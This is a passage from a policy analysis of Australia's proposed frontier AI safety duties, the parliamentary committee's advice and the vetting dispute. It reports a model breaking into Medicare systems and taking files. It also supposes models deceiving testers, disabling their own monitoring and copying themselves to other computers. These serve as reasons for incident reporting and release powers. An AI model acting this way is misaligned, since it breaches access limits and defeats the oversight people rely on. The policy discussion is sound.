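Companies would have to tell the government about incidents quickly. A useful report on the Medicare break-in would have included the time, the systems the model reached, the files it took and whether the security hole was still open. Accounts differ on which incidents the duty would cover. So's list refers to cyber security incidents, while EconoTimes refers to incidents in general. The difference matters because a model that deceives its testers, or disables a monitoring tool on the company's own computers,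 may be an important warning of loss of control without causing a cyber security incident in the usual sense. The rapid review proposed that the government consider mandatory reports of both.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI shows why a reportable incident needs to be defined carefully. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of its categories require an injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so an incident in which a model broke into a website and took statistics might not qualify. Australia would also have to decide whether companies must report incidents in other countries. Those reports could be valuable warnings, since OpenAI found the Australian break-in after a breach of the American company Hugging Face led it to search its records.

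The fifth duty is to publish and maintain a safety and security framework, which explains which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several leading developers already publish one voluntarily, so many of them would have little to write. Under this duty, a regulator could hold a company to its framework, provided that the law requires the company to follow the framework as well as publish it. The law would also need to set minimum contents, because otherwise a company could comply by promising very little.

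Finally, companies would have to comply with standards that are revised as the technology changes. The government has not settled who would write the revisions, how much notice companies would get or whether Parliament could reject a change. Easily revised standards can also become weaker without much public attention, for instance if a company threatens to withhold a new model from Australia.

### How the duties compare with the 2024 guardrails

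| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
| Security | Mainly the protection of data | Controls throughout development and deployment |
| Risk management | Known or foreseeable risks, with monitoring for new ones | Serious risks from the company's models |
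| Evaluation | Testing by the developer, plus certification by the developer, an outside assessor or a government body | Independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Deployers report to developers | Companies report to the government |
| Information | Records for authorities on request, and disclosure of large training runs | Published safety and security frameworks |
| Human control and complaints | Separate guardrails for each | Not among the six duties |
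| Enforcement | Three legislative options, with no decision between them | A new regulator with significant penalties |

The duties apply to far fewer organisations than the guardrails would have, but require more of them on security and incident reporting. When the government released the National AI Plan, the Canberra news outlet Region (2025) wrote that the government had given business what it wanted by pausing work on the guardrails. That is still true for most businesses. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, would have no new obligations under the six duties unless it also built a frontier model.

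The narrower scope answers the objection that the guardrails would have treated a student's translation model like the next GPT. But the proposed duties have no direct equivalent of two useful requirements. The first, that people must be able to intervene in a system and stop it, bears directly on loss of control, and the government could include it under risk management. The second is the disclosure of large training runs.

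### Who counts as a frontier company

The government defines frontier companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, which is adequate as a description but too vague for a legal test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would meet the definition, but it is unclear whether a company whose best model is six months behind theirs would.

California's law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above US$500 million. A company can check whether it meets these thresholds, but a revenue test excludes a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and few customers, and a compute test can go out of date. Australia could instead let the regulator keep and update a list of covered companies, much as a scientific panel might have done for models under the 2024 proposals.

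Even a good test of models would miss some dangerous systems. The Australian Signals Directorate found in 2026 that mid-range models coordinated by good software could match the best models at finding software flaws. The company that writes the coordinating software may never have trained a model, so it would be hard to call it a frontier developer, but it could sell a hacking tool as capable as a frontier company's.

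The government must also decide whether the duties cover all of a frontier company's models or only its most advanced ones. Covering every model would require independent evaluations of small models that pose little danger. But if the duties covered only the most advanced models, a company would have no duties for an older model that millions of people still use and whose weaknesses criminals have had longer to find. One compromise is to require security controls and incident reports for every model, but evaluations only for new models that are clearly more capable than the company's earlier ones.

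### Training abroad, internal models and open weights

The duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). These companies do almost all of their development overseas. If the duty on security during development applied only within Australia, it would cover almost nothing, so the government presumably means to cover training abroad. Whether it succeeds will depend on which companies or activities the law covers.

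OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians but had not released the prototype described earlier to anyone. A law that covers only models supplied in Australia would not have applied to the prototype, but a law that covers every model built by a company that supplies Australians would have, even though the training took place in another country. The broader law is much better suited to loss of control, because a model can escape its developer's restrictions without being on sale.

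It would also cover a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers and sells weaker ones. An internal model can be riskier than a public one because staff may give it broad access to the company's computers and apply fewer safeguards. Britain still has to deal with this too, since the British committee's list of gaps includes controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

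Enforcing the rule abroad would be harder than drafting it. An Australian regulator couldn't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without the company's cooperation or help from American authorities. But it could penalise the company's Australian subsidiary, and the government could stop buying the company's products. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough interest in Australia for these measures to matter to them.

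This leverage is weakest for open-weight models. A laboratory with no office in Australia could publish a model's weights, and thousands of Australians could download them. The duties would not apply unless the laboratory counted as operating in Australia, and even then the regulator would have nobody local to penalise. Evaluation and risk management could still be valuable for an open-weight developer within the regulator's reach, but only if they came before publication. Incident reporting would achieve little, since the developer doesn't see how people use the copies they download.

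The British committee wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Australia could add some protection by putting duties on the websites that host model weights, as the eSafety Commissioner already does for illegal and harmful material. Determined users would find the files elsewhere, but casual misuse would become slightly harder.

### Penalties and the division of work

Albanese said the regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties, but the government has not given amounts. Existing laws show a wide range of possible penalties. California's frontier law allows up to US$1 million per violation, which OpenAI spent on research and development about every 28 minutes in 2025. Australian privacy law allows A$50 million or more for serious breaches, but A$50 million is still less than a day of that spending. A penalty based on worldwide revenue would cost a company of that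 size more, but could be difficult to collect from an overseas company.

Fines also come only after something has gone wrong. If an evaluator found that a model about to go on sale could copy itself to other computers, the regulator would need the power to delay the release, and possibly to order the company to stop using the model internally. The reports of Albanese's announcement describe penalties but no such power. Adding this power would be the clearest improvement the government could make to the plan.

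The government plans to create the regulator through the same legislation as the duties. Beyond that, it has said only that the regulator would work with the Institute. The natural division is for the Institute to study and test models while the regulator investigates companies and punishes breaches. In July, Charlton described the Institute as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", and building a second team to run the same tests would be wasteful.

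Deciding what the testers may tell the regulator is difficult. Suppose a company voluntarily lends the Institute a prototype, and the testers discover that it can disable its own monitoring. If the regulator could fine the company over this discovery, the company might not lend the next prototype. But if the testers had to keep the discovery secret, the regulator could allow the release of a model that another part of government knew was dangerous. A sensible rule would let the Institute pass on any serious danger immediately, with protections like those the rapid review suggested for companies that report incidents. The regulator could still act if the company then released the model without fixing it.

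The two bodies would also compete for staff. Few people in Australia can test a frontier model for hacking or weapons knowledge, and frontier companies pay them far more than governments do. If the regulator hires its specialists from the Institute, Australia may gain enforcement powers but lose its ability to test models.

### When the duties might become law

The government has not announced a date for introducing the duties. Albanese said in a July speech that he expected to introduce legislation for national AI standards in early 2027, according to Information Age. According to So, the six duties would go into that legislation, alongside renewable energy requirements for data centres and protections for copyright holders. Albanese gave the early 2027 date when the bill had no frontier duties, and the government has not confirmed that it still applies.

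Combining these subjects would make the bill more important but easier to delay. A senator might support incident reporting but oppose the copyright provisions, and a state government might object to the rules on where data centres can go. The frontier duties affect only a handful of companies, and at least one of those companies says it supports some of the duties. The duties would probably pass faster in a separate bill, although the government might then lose some of its bargaining power over the rest.

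### The joint committee's October letter

Parliament set up its joint committee on AI before the government learned of the Medicare incident. In its 20 August statement, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), the Coalition described AI as a moral, strategic and economic challenge and welcomed the government's support for the inquiry. By its October hearings, the committee had the Medicare break-in to investigate.

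On 12 October, the committee sent Albanese a letter with its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. To train models in Australia, companies would have to give the security agencies an early look at their new models, Xinhua reports. The committee also called for an immediate review of how the government protects its own data. Other recommendations dealt with copyright, AI infrastructure and a permanent parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new regulation.

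An expert inside a company can learn things that an outside evaluator would miss. An evaluator may see one model for a few weeks, whereas a resident expert could watch the company handle a series of worrying results and notice if it began to explain them away. In the Medicare case, a resident expert could have warned Australia while OpenAI was still investigating privately, but probably no earlier, because the company's own staff missed the break-in at first.

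The terms for resident experts would need to specify who employs them, which meetings and records they can see, and what protects them from dismissal for reporting bad news. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and American authorities might object to Australian officials working with the most advanced American technology. The government did not include resident experts among the six duties, but it could allow them as one form of independent evaluation.

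The proposed condition on training would give the security agencies early access only to models trained in Australia, not to those trained in America or China. A company could easily avoid the condition by training elsewhere. The duty to allow independent evaluation would be more useful here if it applied to every frontier company operating in Australia, wherever it trained its models.

### The dispute over vetting

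The letter caused an argument about the committee's independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that a senior adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. The adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some of the content. Senator David Pocock complained that the chair had been given no time to consider changes. He was increasingly concerned that the government was using the committee "to serve a political purpose".

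The chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, and her deputy, Duniam, insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey said that not every member agreed with the overall approach but they had reached a consensus on the letter. She described the inquiry as an effort to get "above politics". Their defence carries some weight because Duniam was from the opposition and had no obvious reason to help the prime minister's office.

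The mark-ups show that the government commented on advice it was about to receive, but not that the adviser weakened any recommendation on frontier safety. The letter kept the two recommendations that would have been most awkward for AI companies, resident experts and early access. Pocock's complaint was still reasonable, because the mark-ups make it harder to tell whether the committee had persuaded the government or had recommended what the government already planned. Albanese announced independent evaluation and incident reporting four weeks later.

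### The final report

The committee delivered its final report in late November with more than 40 recommendations, many of them about how ordinary organisations use AI. In recommendation 44, for example, the committee asks the government to work with unions and industry on productivity, especially in small and medium-sized businesses, according to Dynamic Business. It also recommends earlier consultation with workers and payments to creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

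The committee's recommendations that matter more for frontier risk include a safety regulator, which it noted Albanese had already announced, and a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The parliamentary committee would be a useful check on the sixth duty because its members could question the regulator whenever it revised the standards, though they would need technical advisers to do this well.

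The third concerns frontier training. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported building the capability to train frontier models in Australia, but wanted to impose conditions on the companies that do so and reserve some computing capacity for domestic use. Reserved capacity could let the Institute and universities test large models, although they would still need the developer's permission to test a closed one.

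The government does not have to accept any of these recommendations. Technology executives interviewed for Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called them a solid start, provided they led to action. Charlie Farah of the data company Qlik welcomed the attention to data governance. The government can learn little about the frontier measures from this sort of approval, because companies like Qlik sell or use AI tools and would not have to meet the six duties.

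### How companies and critics responded

OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation. At the October hearing, Kwon had already supported mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare break-in. This support is useful, but it committed the company to little beyond what it had just promised, which was to report such incidents sooner. A legal duty would also make its competitors do the same. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports evaluations before release and a power to stop a model. The government should listen to OpenAI on how training works, but also to people who wouldn't benefit from making the duties easy to meet.

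Before the announcement, Anthropic had asked governments to impose safety obligations on AI companies, while Google and Microsoft had warned the joint committee about over-regulation. Google objected mainly to rules that differ from those overseas. Requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents should cause it little difficulty in that respect, because California and the European Union already have versions of both. A separate Australian evaluation of every new model would be a bigger burden, unless the regulator accepted tests by the British institute or another trusted body.

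The duties overlap heavily with what safety advocates wanted. In 2025, the charity Good Ancestors asked the government to make developers publish their safety frameworks, assess their models' dangerous abilities and report incidents. The plan includes some form of each. The government has not announced an equivalent of the charity's request for higher standards for open-weight models.

Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance made a different criticism in *AI Select Committee*, published by The Point, an initiative of the Australia Institute think tank. Newland argued that concern about systems escaping human control was drawing attention away from what people already do with AI, such as making sexualised images of women and synthetic child abuse material. She complained that the committee had not asked about these harms. The six duties would probably do little about many of them,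 since an abuser can use a much older image generator from a company far from the frontier.

That supports having other laws as well, such as the digital duty of care, but it is a weak reason to drop the frontier duties. Her sharper point was that the government was inconsistent. It had argued that online platforms could not be trusted to regulate themselves, yet it welcomed AI developers as partners in the country's economic future and asked how to attract their investment. Pocock made a related complaint, which the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper summed up in the headline "Major parties put AI ahead of community" (CPA's *Pocock*, 2026).

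### Attracting frontier training to Australia

The government does want that investment. In his July speech, Albanese said he was serious about attracting frontier AI and wanted Australia to design and make AI as well as adopt it. He also said that no government could "press pause" on AI and that trying to do so would leave Australia open to risks created elsewhere. MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) reports that he repeated the aim to the Business Council of Australia on 25 August, adding that investment in frontier AI and large training data centres must keep its social licence, or public acceptance. The government presented the November duties as a way to both build trust and attract investment.

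Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, which meant it had to "attract training compute to Australia". This overstates the case, because a regulator could demand incident reports and evaluations from any company that wanted Australian customers, even if no models were trained in the country.

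Arabia is right that local training would make some of the duties easier to enforce. Inspectors could visit the data centre, and a court could order its operator to preserve records or cut off the power. But the people who run the training might be in San Francisco, and the company could copy the finished weights overseas within hours. Australia would have authority over the building and the chips without necessarily controlling the model. It would also have to protect the weights stored there from theft by foreign intelligence services and criminals.

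The greater danger is that the investment makes the government reluctant to regulate. A data centre can bring construction jobs, tax revenue and demand for new power stations. A minister who had promised these to voters might hesitate to support a regulator that wanted to suspend the owner's newest model. The company could exploit this by hinting that it might build its next centre in another country. An independent regulator with secure funding would be harder to pressure, which is a good reason to settle its powers before the companies commit their money.

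Copyright makes the bargain harder. Arabia called the existing licensing arrangements the first and main barrier to training in Australia, and Anthropic had asked for targeted exemptions. The joint committee wanted frontier training and also wanted developers to pay Australian creators. A company that can train elsewhere without paying has an obvious reason to do so. The government could offer cheap renewable power or quick planning approvals in return, but it should not offer weaker safety duties, because a badly tested model would also harm people outside the company.

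The design of the duties can reduce this tension. A condition that applies only to training in Australia, such as the committee's proposal on early access, makes the country less attractive than its competitors. Applying the duties to every frontier company operating in Australia would avoid this, because a developer would have the same obligations whether it trained a model in Sydney or Texas. The government could then compete for data centres on power, land and political stability without offering weaker safety duties.
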